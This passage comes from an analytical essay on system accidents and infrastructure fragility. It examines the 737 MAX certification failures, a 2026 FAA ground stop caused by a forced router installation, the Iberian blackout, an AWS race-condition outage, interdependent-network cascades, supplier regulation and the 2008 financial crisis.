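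A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight with the same fault. The captain switched off the stabiliser motor, turned it on again, saw the problem return and switched it back off. The crew then turned the stabiliser's wheel by hand for the rest of the flight. Operators at Davis-Besse had likewise recovered from almost the same event that operators at Three Mile Island later failed to control.

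After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add the switch-off procedure to the flight manual. On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX appear to have followed it, but the stabiliser was already holding the nose down. The Joint Authorities panel found that the manual wheel could become hard to turn at high speed in this condition. Flight data suggest that the crew restored electric power shortly before the crash. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

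### What the international panel found

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review in June 2019 with members from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding how to certify a modified aircraft. Those rules covered only changes and the areas affected by changes. The angle-of-attack sensor fell into neither group, because Boeing had not altered it and the new MCAS software did not affect it. But the software depended on the sensor, so the panel recommended that regulators also examine areas that affect a change.

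Analysts also missed interactions because they concentrated on the worst case. Boeing had analyzed the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with a false reading from the other. It had already classed this combination as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. It did not separately study a single false reading, which seemed less serious but led to both crashes. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC had made the same mistake by concentrating on large leaks rather than small ones.

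The panel also questioned one of Boeing's probability calculations. Boeing had to show that an MCAS failure in the "hazardous" category had a probability of no more than one in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, a figure for how often the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions, so the failure itself could have a probability as high as one in 10,000. The panel believed that the FAA had intended the one-in-1,000 figure for selecting test flights. The calculation also assumes that the failure and the flight conditions are independent, but software that wrongly pushes the nose down can itself put an aircraft into unusual conditions.

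The safety documents did not keep up with the design. Boeing certified the aircraft with Revision E of the MCAS requirements, but the panel found no documented safety analysis of any revision after C, which covered only high speeds. Boeing removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual around the time it added the low-speed function. It had also presented the function as familiar because a military tanker already used a version of it, but the tanker's version compared two sensors.

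The FAA was poorly placed to notice such interactions. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while the Boeing unit that certified designs on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500. The FAA initially kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, then handed it to that unit. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but descriptions of it were scattered across many documents that went to different groups. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

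*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, was harsher. It attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The Joint Authorities panel reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA, but held that delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. The two accounts agree on the central point that an aircraft could satisfy the certification process and still be unsafe.

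The panel explained part of the problem by distinguishing complicated systems from complex ones, in which small causes can have very large effects. It concluded that an aircraft alone may be merely complicated, but an aircraft with its crew is complex. Perrow would define complexity differently, since a small crack can destroy a dam without any mysterious interaction. Still, the panel had identified a real mistake in where the analysts set the boundary of the system, because they had studied the machine in detail but represented the pilots by a few assumptions.

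### Changes to US law and rules

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once for each high reading, and to leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA asked an independent team to evaluate the new design and let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the team's work.

A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, whose provisions correspond closely to the faults in the MCAS assessment. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. When they significantly change an existing airliner, they must assess the effects of failures on the whole aircraft, using realistic response times for pilots. The FAA must also check assumptions about human behaviour before it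 delegates certain safety reviews.

The FAA took longer to change its rules. An expert group had recommended changes to its main safety-assessment rule in 2001, and the panel complained that manufacturers could still use "geriatric guidance" because the FAA had not adopted them. The FAA revised the rule in August 2024, adding new limits on hidden faults that leave an aircraft one further failure from disaster. In April 2024 it had also required aircraft manufacturers to run formal safety management systems. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, a task the agency had taken back after the crashes.

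Congress's 2020 act required any airliner approved after December 2022 to have a modern system for ranking and explaining alarms. When two further versions of the MAX missed that deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick shaker. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if all versions had similar cockpits. This argument has some merit, but it could justify keeping an old design indefinitely.

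New duties also do little to reduce the gap in expertise between regulators and industry. Stubblefield (2026) warns in *Boeing 737 Max* that oversight tends to move into the industry when innovation outpaces regulators' knowledge. An assessment of the whole aircraft helps only if someone outside the company can tell when it is wrong.

### System accident or design failure?

The crashes have some features of a system accident. A single false reading produced symptoms in several apparently separate instruments, and the pilots had little time to work out what connected them. There was also more than one fault. The House Committee's staff found that a cockpit alert meant to show that the sensors disagreed did not work on many aircraft, and that people had missed at least three chances to catch the faulty Lion Air sensor before the crash.

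But Boeing had deliberately connected the sensor to the software, creating the dangerous link, and standard engineering practice called for comparing sensors or limiting how far the software could move the stabiliser. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The accident does not meet Perrow's definition, because designers could anticipate the interaction and some of them did.

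The second crash is even harder to call unforeseeable. After the first, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency relied on the new instructions to pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people usually knew of the hazards behind technological disasters but did not act on them, contrary to the common view that such disasters are freak accidents. Barkett and colleagues similarly treat the MAX as a case of organisational drift, in which each increase in the software's authority was assessed as acceptable. The evidence supports this reading. The MAX was a design and oversight failure, and interactive complexity explains mainly why the pilots found the problem so hard to diagnose.

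Boeing's assumptions may have suited some crews better than others. The Joint Authorities panel noted that the FAA required pilots to have 1,500 hours' experience before joining an American airline, while some countries did not. Defenders of the design can point out that the pilots on the earlier Lion Air flight coped, but differences between crews make the design harder to defend because Boeing was selling the aircraft worldwide.

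### Why airliners are usually safe anyway

If regulators' methods are so fragile, the safety of airliners needs explaining. The Joint Authorities panel put the recent worldwide average at one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Downer's explanation, developed at book length in *Rational Accidents* (2024), is the best available defence of aviation regulators, though they usually give a different one.

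Downer argues that tests and models cannot establish reliability as high as the FAA requires, because nobody can know that a test resembles real flight in every respect that matters. For instance, the FAA fires freshly killed birds into running engines, but engineers still dispute which birds to use, how many and at what speed. Regulators actually rely on the record of earlier airliners, which is a good guide to how a new one will perform because the designs are so similar.

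Airliner safety depends on three practices. Manufacturers change designs slowly. For example, they adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after decades of military use. Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for millions of hours, which exposes rare faults. Investigators study each accident closely, and engineers correct the design. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators found that metal fatigue had started at the corners of openings in the fuselage, and manufacturers adopted rounded windows. Such lessons remain useful only while later aircraft have similar designs.

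Concorde was radically new, so it lacked this inheritance. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash. An airliner type with the recent average crash rate would have about a 2 per cent chance of a crash in that many flights. Downer concludes that Concorde was much less reliable than ordinary jets. That is probably right, but the evidence is one accident, and airliners crashed more often in Concorde's time than now.

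Reactors are in a similar position. About 400 were operating before the Fukushima accident, in many designs that builders had adapted to individual sites. Even if all 400 had run for 60 years without an accident, they would have accumulated only about 210 million hours, well short of the billion that aviation regulators have in mind. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely more on tests and models than aviation regulators do. The same would be true of any new or rarely built technology.

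Downer's argument justifies much of the Changed Product Rule. Concentrating on what is new makes sense if the unchanged parts have proved themselves over millions of flights. But that experience is evidence only about a part in the role it played on those flights. On earlier 737s, a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor could not move the stabiliser. Boeing kept the sensor but made this possible. Decades of flying had shown how often the sensors gave false readings, but not what would happen when a false reading could move the stabiliser.

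One weakness of the argument is that "similar" has no agreed measure. Some aviation engineers regard composite airframes as a radical innovation. Downer acknowledges their view but sets it aside because military aircraft had already used the materials. Anyone who decides which designs are new only after seeing their safety records can make the theory fit every case, by classing the reliable aircraft as stable and Concorde as novel. Regulators need to make that judgement beforehand, and the Joint Authorities panel found that they had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support the safety improvements in current rules. During certification, no one at the FAA doubted that the MAX qualified as a version of the 737.

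## How do small faults spread through national infrastructure?

The FAA approves an airliner before it carries passengers, but engineers have to rebuild national infrastructure while people use it. Old and new equipment therefore run side by side for years in combinations that nobody planned as a whole. In November 2026, one such combination at a radio site in southern Arkansas stopped nearly all departing flights in the United States for almost five hours.

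### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

American air traffic controllers direct high-altitude flights from 22 regional centres. Their radio conversations and radar data travel over a telecommunications network that a contractor, L3Harris, owns and manages for the FAA. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) reports that the FAA had converted 3,700 of the network's copper lines to fibre and had 1,500 left to convert. The FAA was also replacing about 2,000 ageing routers, which direct data across the network. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, called such replacements "ordinary course-of-business stuff".

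Technicians tried and failed to install a new device at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and returned on Friday 13 November. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) quotes Bedford's later testimony to Congress about what followed. A flaw in the site's fibre line kept the device from configuring itself properly, but the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a reaction on a backup copper line, and a flood of signalling messages spread from there across the network.

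The FAA put the flood at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds (Scribner, 2026, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*), or 200 to 250 a second. Modern equipment can normally handle that load, but the network's older equipment, which gives each signal a fixed time slot on a shared line, became unstable.

The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres lost radar and radio signals intermittently, sometimes on both primary and backup lines. The FAA halted departures in the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Investigators traced the surge to El Dorado and possibly to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where another new device had also malfunctioned. The network stabilised after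 L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites.

Counts of the disruption vary widely. Burke reports nearly 10,000 cancellations, while Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (2026) reports nearly 20,000. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

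### Rival accounts of the cause

Bedford blamed "a bad installation and a bad configuration" that exposed a flaw in the network's design. He testified that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed the flaw until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". His account suggests these were the faulty fibre, the forced configuration and the backup line. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reported that the finding was still preliminary.

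The day before Bedford testified, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said a recent change from copper to fibre had "compounded" it. The company did not mention a flaw in the fibre, the failed attempt in October or a technician who forced anything through. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the new device, replied that the device was a bridge between old and new circuits, not a router, and that it had worked "exactly as it was configured". HPE added that it did not make the router for which L3Harris had requested new software. Cisco, which had made the old routers, did not comment.

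These accounts could all be partly true, since a forced configuration may have exposed an incompatibility that had done no harm elsewhere. But they differ on who was responsible. If L3Harris is right, each device may have met its own specification, and years of testing had missed a bad pairing, whereas Bedford's account implies that a work crew carried on despite a clear sign of trouble. Neither source was neutral, since L3Harris holds a contract worth at least $1.7 billion to upgrade the network and Bedford was asking Congress for money to replace it.

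### Was it a system accident?

The outage meets most of Perrow's criteria. Several small faults combined in a way the network's managers had not expected, and the government said that 68 similar installations had caused no problems. The backup line at El Dorado spread the trouble to the rest of the network. At the control centres, the backup lines faltered along with the primary ones, so they did not reliably protect against this fault.

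The outage does not meet Perrow's later condition that everyone tried hard to be safe, because the crew forced the installation through despite the failure in October. But a technician who does this might expect to lose one radio site, not to disturb 17 control centres. Carelessness can explain why the device malfunctioned, but not why a problem at one site reached most of the country. Perrow's original, purely structural definition is more useful on that point.

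The 68 successful installations were also weaker evidence than they appeared. If each installation had the same independent chance of causing trouble, 68 successes would still be compatible with a rate as high as about 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Across 2,000 replacements, that rate would mean more than 80 incidents. Success at a site with sound fibre is also little evidence of how an installation would go at a site with a flawed line.

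Leveson and colleagues argued that air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled its parts. The ground stop partly supports this, since controllers could hold flights on the ground while flights already in the air landed. But sectors that look separate on a map depended on one network, and the system had very little slack to prevent delays, though it had plenty to prevent collisions.

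### What the official remedies would fix

The FAA disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. L3Harris asked the router's manufacturer to change its software and promised better monitoring. Installation of new devices stopped on 17 November. Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress his department had to watch its contractors more closely. The administration also requested $50.1 billion for modernisation, on top of $12.5 billion that Congress had approved the year before.

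Disabling the broadcasts best suits a failure caused by interaction, because it removes one way a site can disturb the others, whatever the initial fault. The same reasoning would lead the FAA to limit how many messages each site can send, put barriers between regions and give each centre a backup that shares no equipment with its primary line. The FAA would also require crews to install new devices at night instead of on a Friday afternoon, and to restore the old device whenever an installation failed. The software change is narrower, since it deals mainly with the combination that has already occurred.

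Better testing might have found that combination. Slashdot's *FAA Identifies Patches for Last Week's Flight-Grounding Router Issue* (2026) cites a CNN report, based on an unnamed source, that investigators had recreated the fault in a laboratory. Engineers cannot test every possible site. If sites differ in 20 features with two settings each, there are more than a million possibilities. But engineers can test every combination of settings for any three features. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features from 20, each with eight combinations of settings, which makes 9,120 cases. Each test covers 1,140 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. The method finds only interactions among listed features, so it could have caught this fault only if someone had listed "faulty fibre".

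The halt to installations prevented an immediate repeat, but it also prolonged the mixture of old and new equipment that had made the flood so damaging.

This is the best argument for modernisation, because a finished fibre network would have no antiquated equipment for such a flood to overwhelm. The FAA spends about $1 billion a year maintaining the old network, and L3Harris calls its copper lines "increasingly unsupportable". *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing* (Skinner, 2026) quotes Bedford's testimony that without money for modernisation passengers would face "more delays, more cancellations, and more frustrations". The Senate Commerce Committee assumed the same remedy when it titled its hearing on modernisation *Preventing the Next Ground Stop*.

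Yet an upgrade triggered the outage, and a faster programme would mean more changes every month. Two months earlier, federal auditors had found that the FAA's overhaul lacked a reliable cost estimate and an integrated schedule, according to the GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026). An integrated schedule shows which jobs depend on which others, so the lack of one affects safe installation as well as the budget. Representative Troy Nehls complained that the FAA had deployed less than 20 per cent of its previous modernisation programme, begun in 2003. New equipment would also create a common-cause risk if every site ran the same software. The case for spending is strong, but the money will make the network less fragile only if some of it pays for isolating sites from one another.

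### The other outages of November 2026

Within about a week of the ground stop, Microsoft, several American banks, Apple and the National Security Agency's internal network also had outages. In *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal found that the public evidence pointed to separate technical causes, not a cyberattack. Some people suspected an AI air traffic planning tool that the FAA had introduced days earlier, but Duffy denied that it was connected to the core radar and tracking systems.

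Segal's less direct explanation was that AI tools were finding flaws in widely used software so quickly that companies had to rush out repairs, which sometimes break things. That would be an unusual common cause, in which systems with no technical link fail together because their owners are under the same pressure. It remains speculation, and it doesn't explain the ground stop well, because the work at El Dorado was part of a long-running replacement programme. Unrelated outages will also sometimes happen in the same week by chance.

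### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025 without anything like the forced installation at El Dorado. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout in its final report (2026) to many interacting factors, which together drove up the voltage until power plants disconnected themselves.

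Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment can raise the voltage by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power. Long transmission lines supply reactive power when they carry little load, so a lightly loaded grid tends towards high voltage.

Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth, at first mainly within the Iberian Peninsula and then between it and the rest of continental Europe. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines within Spain. Both were normal responses, but they left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

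At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off about 355 megawatts of generation. Solar and wind plants in other provinces also disconnected, and within about 20 seconds Spain had lost more than 2,000 megawatts. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the remaining plants and caused more to disconnect. By 12:33:24 the grid had collapsed. Operators restored Portugal's transmission network shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning.

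Disconnecting at high voltage protects a plant's own equipment, but it is dangerous when hundreds of plants are set to do it, because each disconnection makes the next more likely. Spain's rules did little to stop this chain reaction. Most wind and solar plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power, so they did not absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose, and they absorbed less whenever they cut their output. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of continental Europe, and this left a narrow margin before protective devices acted. The last automatic defence, disconnecting customers to match the lost generation, reduced the load on the lines and so tended to raise the voltage further.

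Perrow's term for such speed and mutual reinforcement is tight coupling. It is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the interaction, because engineers understood each contributing factor and Spanish authorities had for several years considered letting wind and solar plants help control the voltage. The regulator approved that change in June 2025, less than two months after the blackout. Still, continental Europe had never had a blackout from a cascade of rising voltage, and its automatic defences were better suited to a shortage of generation.

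### Two automated processes at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region, and apps, banking services and government websites that relied on that region stopped working. AWS explained the cause in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*.

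Other programs find DynamoDB by its name, which the internet's domain name system translates into numerical addresses. At AWS, a program called the Planner drew up lists of these addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. The Enactors worked independently in separate zones so that updates would continue if one failed, but they interfered with one another.

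1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner kept issuing newer lists. A second Enactor quickly applied one of them and started a clean-up to delete lists that were many versions old.
3. The slow Enactor finally applied its list to DynamoDB's main address, overwriting the newer one. Its original check was by then out of date.
4. The clean-up deleted the old list, although it was now in use. This removed every address for the service in that region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

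Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. One program was slow, but none had broken down, and each followed its instructions. Dulac and colleagues complained that Perrow's definition excludes accidents of this kind. AWS ran more than one Enactor to protect against losing one, and the collision could not have happened without that redundancy.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but full recovery took nearly 12 hours more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relies on DynamoDB to keep renewing its lease on each one. When the database returned, the system had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before it could finish, a condition AWS calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart machines. Later, new servers came online before their network settings had reached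 them. Automatic health checks alternately passed and failed, so the load balancers that distribute traffic kept removing working capacity.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition. It also decided to limit how much capacity its traffic-distributing equipment can remove at once when health checks fail. The limit would help regardless of why the checks failed, much as a cap on messages would have helped the FAA. AWS's equipment was far newer than the FAA's, so replacing old technology does not by itself remove the danger.

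### When two networks depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) examines whether mutual dependence changes how a network fails, using a 2003 blackout in Italy as an example. Power stations needed a communications network to control them, and that network needed electricity from the power stations.

One model of cascading failure has two networks with the same number of nodes. Each node is paired with one node in the other network, and neither can work without its partner. To work, a node must also belong to the largest connected cluster in its own network. The cascade starts when a random share of the nodes in the first network fails. Their partners in the second network fail too, which breaks that network into pieces. Nodes outside its largest cluster then fail, causing their partners in the first network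 to fail, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

Suppose the links within each network are random, with an average of *k* links per node. If *p* is the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and *x* the share still working at the end, a single network obeys

x = p(1 − e^(−kx))

and a pair of interdependent networks obeys

x = p(1 − e^(−kx))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. The equation for the pair squares it because a node and its partner must both have one. With an average of four links per node, the equations give these results:

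| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks steadily and falls apart only when 75 per cent of its nodes have failed. The pair holds up almost as well at first, then collapses completely between 38 and 39 per cent. An operator who extrapolated from small failures would not foresee this. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that networks with a few highly connected hubs, which normally withstand random failures, become more vulnerable when they depend on each other.

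The abrupt collapse relies on strong assumptions. Every node depends on exactly one partner, chosen at random, and has no battery, spare supplier or manual control. Nobody repairs anything, and a small cluster cut off from the main one counts as failed even if it could run by itself. In a follow-up the same year, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work without a partner. That result supports providing generators for hospitals and batteries for telephone masts.

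The model also leaves out the physics of what the networks carry. *Reducing cascading failure risk by increasing infrastructure network interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compared it with more detailed models of a power grid and its communications network. In all but the most extreme case, closer links between the two made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications network to contain a cascade. The outages of 2025 and 2026 do not resemble the simple model either. Each started with a tiny share of the nodes, and the one at El Dorado spread because the links were working, so engineers ended it by cutting them. The model gives good reason not to assume that large failures are scaled-up small ones, but it cannot be used to estimate how near a real network is to collapse.

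### EU and UK rules on suppliers to finance

When AWS failed, customers of several British banks lost access to their accounts at the same time. A regulator who examined each bank separately might have found that each had a reasonable contract with a reliable supplier, but missed that they all used the same supplier. The European Union and the United Kingdom have both passed laws to address this shared dependence.

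Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of their IT contracts and consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier. European supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system. They consider how widespread the damage from a supplier's failure would be, how important its customers are, how easily those customers could switch, and whether firms rely on it through subcontractors. In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 companies as critical, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

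In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must map the people, technology and other companies that its important services depend on, test its response to severe disruptions and report serious incidents. The regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury had still not designated any suppliers by the time of the AWS outage that October, and the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to ask why.

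Under both laws, authorities therefore consider shared dependence when they select suppliers, which is an advance on supervising banks one at a time. After selection, the work is mostly company by company. An EU supervisor assesses how each critical supplier manages its own risks, and a British supplier maps its own dependencies. Such a review might have led AWS to test how its servers would recover if DynamoDB vanished from the address system. It would have been much less likely to find the race between the Enactors, which AWS's own engineers had missed.

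Links between suppliers get less attention. If two cloud companies use the same telecommunications carrier or regional power grid, a bank that pays both for safety is less protected than it thinks. The EU law gives supervisors a way to look for such links, because a joint forum must assess the findings on all critical suppliers together every year. The registers could supply much of the data. The law also allows supervisors to run joint crisis exercises across sectors, but it describes these as practice for responding to cyberattacks, whereas the failures at El Dorado, in Spain and at AWS all began during routine operation or maintenance.

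## Was the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident?

Banks share suppliers and also depend on one another for money. In 2007 and 2008, losses on American home loans spread through these financial links to firms far from the housing market. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke recalls in *Crisis and Panic*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, that all but one of America's most important financial firms came close to failing. Several social scientists called the crisis a normal accident, but Perrow, who had coined the term, disagreed.

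### How mortgages became insured securities

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the homeowner stops paying. Before the crisis, many lenders sold their mortgages, and other firms turned them into investments. *Regulating Complexity in Financial Markets* (Schwarcz, 2010) and *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* (Guillén and Suárez, 2010) describe the main stages.

1. A company that existed only to own loans bought a large pool of mortgages. It raised the money by selling mortgage-backed securities, and paid their holders from the homeowners' monthly payments.
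2. The company sold the securities in slices. The holders of junior slices took the first losses, and the holders of senior slices lost money only if defaults passed a set level.
3. A second company bought a mixture of loans and other debts and sold slices of that pool, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A third could buy slices of CDOs and repeat the process.
4. An investor could insure a slice with a credit default swap, paying a regular fee to a seller who promised to pay out if the debt defaulted.

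Schwarcz argues that this complexity arose mainly because investors wanted securities that suited their needs, not because anyone wanted to cause confusion. Harford (2011), in *What we can learn from a nuclear reactor*, compares the repackaged mortgages to safety devices that introduced new ways to fail.

Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages, and one slice of it loses money only if more than ten of them default. A second pool holds 100 such slices, each from a different mortgage pool, and one slice of this second pool loses money only if more than ten of those 100 do. If mortgage defaults are independent, the chances are as follows.

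| Chance that each mortgage defaults | Chance of loss on the first slice | Chance of loss on the slice of slices |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 1% | About 1 in 40 million |
| 10% | About 42% | Almost certain |

An analyst who put the mortgage default rate at 5 per cent when it was 10 would be wrong about the mortgages by a factor of two, but would mistake a near-certain loss for an almost impossible one. A national fall in house prices raises the default rate in every pool at once, like a common-cause failure in a set of backup pumps.

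Analysts had little data that could correct such a mistake. Guillén and Suárez point out that the data included no devastating mortgage crisis and that many of the new borrowers had no track record. From about 2000, Wall Street firms increasingly estimated the risk of CDOs from the market prices of credit default swaps instead of from past defaults. This method assumed that the market had priced the swaps correctly, and firms that used it could all make the same error.

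The insurance was also weaker than it looked, because sellers of credit default swaps did not have to be regulated insurers or set aside enough capital to cover their potential losses. The insurance group AIG sold so many swaps that its failure would have hurt banks around the world, and the US government rescued it with about $180 billion.

### How short-term borrowing tied the holders together

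Many holders of these securities had bought them with borrowed money. Guillén and Suárez report that the investment banks Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and Morgan Stanley held assets worth more than 30 times their own capital. At that ratio, a fall of just over 3 per cent in the value of the assets wipes out the firm's capital.

A much smaller fall can force it to sell. Suppose a firm has $300 of assets, funded by $10 of capital and $290 of debt. If prices fall by 1 per cent, it has $297 of assets and $7 of capital. To return to a ratio of 30 to one, it may hold only $210 of assets, so it must sell $87 worth, or 29 per cent of what it owns. A firm that started at ten to one would have to sell only 9 per cent. When many firms sell the same securities, they push the price down again and force one another to sell more. Schwarcz adds that accounting rules sped up this spiral, because firms had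 to value many assets at current market prices even when panic had driven those prices down.

The borrowing was also very short-term. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm sells securities and promises to buy them back, often the next day, which amounts to a secured loan. Commercial paper is an unsecured loan that a company typically repays within weeks or months. A firm that pays for long-lived assets this way has to keep finding lenders as its loans come due.

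Money market funds were among the biggest lenders. Savers treated them much like bank accounts, because the funds kept the price of a share at $1 by rounding its value to the nearest cent. Rounding rewards investors who leave first. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and $99.60 of assets. Each share is worth 99.6 cents, but investors can cash it in for $1. If the owners of 50 shares take out $50, the rest have only $49.60, or 99.2 cents a share. That rounds to 99 cents, so the fund must now price its shares below $1, which the industry calls "breaking the buck".

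### From falling house prices to a run on money market funds

When house prices fell, more homeowners defaulted and mortgage securities lost value. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Lehman had by then built up property investments worth more than four times its capital. Its lenders lost confidence, and it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008.

The Reserve Primary Fund, the oldest money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's commercial paper (McGraw Hill, *Commercial paper and the crisis*). This was only a little over 1 per cent of the fund's assets, but it was enough to push the fund's share value below $1. The fund had once told investors that it did not buy commercial paper, then quietly changed its strategy until commercial paper made up half its assets.

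Investors then fled from funds that had never lent to Lehman. Within a week, they withdrew $285 billion from "prime" funds, which lend mainly to private firms. One of these, run by Putnam Investments, could not sell its assets fast enough and stopped repaying its investors. Others tried to sell commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate debt, to dealers who were not answering the telephone. These funds mainly held such debt, not home loans, yet losses that began in housing forced them to sell. Manufacturers then struggled to borrow. In an explanation that Crane Data reproduces, Bernanke traced this chain from Lehman to General Motors.

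| Link | Could outsiders see it beforehand? | Time to react |
|---|---|---|
| House prices to mortgage securities | They could see defaults rising, but often not who would bear the losses | Months |
| Mortgage securities to Lehman's lenders | Largely, because Lehman's heavy borrowing was well known | Months of unease, then days |
| Lehman to the Reserve Primary Fund | Only by checking the fund's reports after its quiet change of strategy | Hours |
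| Reserve Primary to other money market funds | They could see the funds' holdings, but not how other investors would behave | One to three days |
| Money market funds to industrial companies | Yes, because the funds held over 40% of commercial paper | Days |

In the fourth link, investors ran on the funds because they feared that others would run first. The Commission notes that investors generally knew which funds had lent to Lehman, since funds had to publish details of their holdings at least quarterly. Better disclosure of assets would have done little to ease that fear.

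A safeguard had also hidden some of the danger in money market funds. McCabe (2010), in *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises*, explains that the companies behind the funds, known as sponsors, had voluntarily covered the funds' losses for decades. Between 1983 and Lehman's bankruptcy, only one fund, a small one, had lost investors' money. In 2007 sponsors absorbed losses on asset-backed commercial paper, and investors again lost nothing. The funds therefore looked safer than the loans they held, and each depended on the health of its sponsor. During the 2008 run, institutions withdrew more from funds whose sponsors looked more likely to default.

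Harford describes another way the crisis spread, through AIG. Bonds that AIG had insured took on its credit rating, so when agencies downgraded AIG, the bonds lost their ratings too. Regulators' rules then required some banks to sell the bonds, even if those banks had no involvement with risky mortgages. The insurance and the rules each made sense, but together they forced sales in a falling market.

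The run on the money market funds slowed after 19 September, when the Treasury guaranteed their shares and the Federal Reserve offered to finance purchases of the commercial paper they held. These measures stopped the cascade even though no one had mapped every connection.

### Why safe banks can form an unsafe system

Banks can share investments as well as suppliers, and a supervisor who checks them one at a time can miss this danger too. Suppose two banks each hold one kind of loan, and each kind has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, independently of the other. Each bank then has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. If the banks swap half their loans, and each can survive the collapse of one kind, each has only a 1 per cent chance of failing. A supervisor checking them separately would judge each bank ten times safer. But the two banks would now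 always fail together, so the chance of losing both is still 1 per cent.

In 2007 the International Monetary Fund, quoted by Guillén and Suárez, reported that financial institutions had enough capital and profit to absorb "direct losses". This assessment covered banks' losses on their own mortgage investments, but forced sales and runs did much of the later damage.

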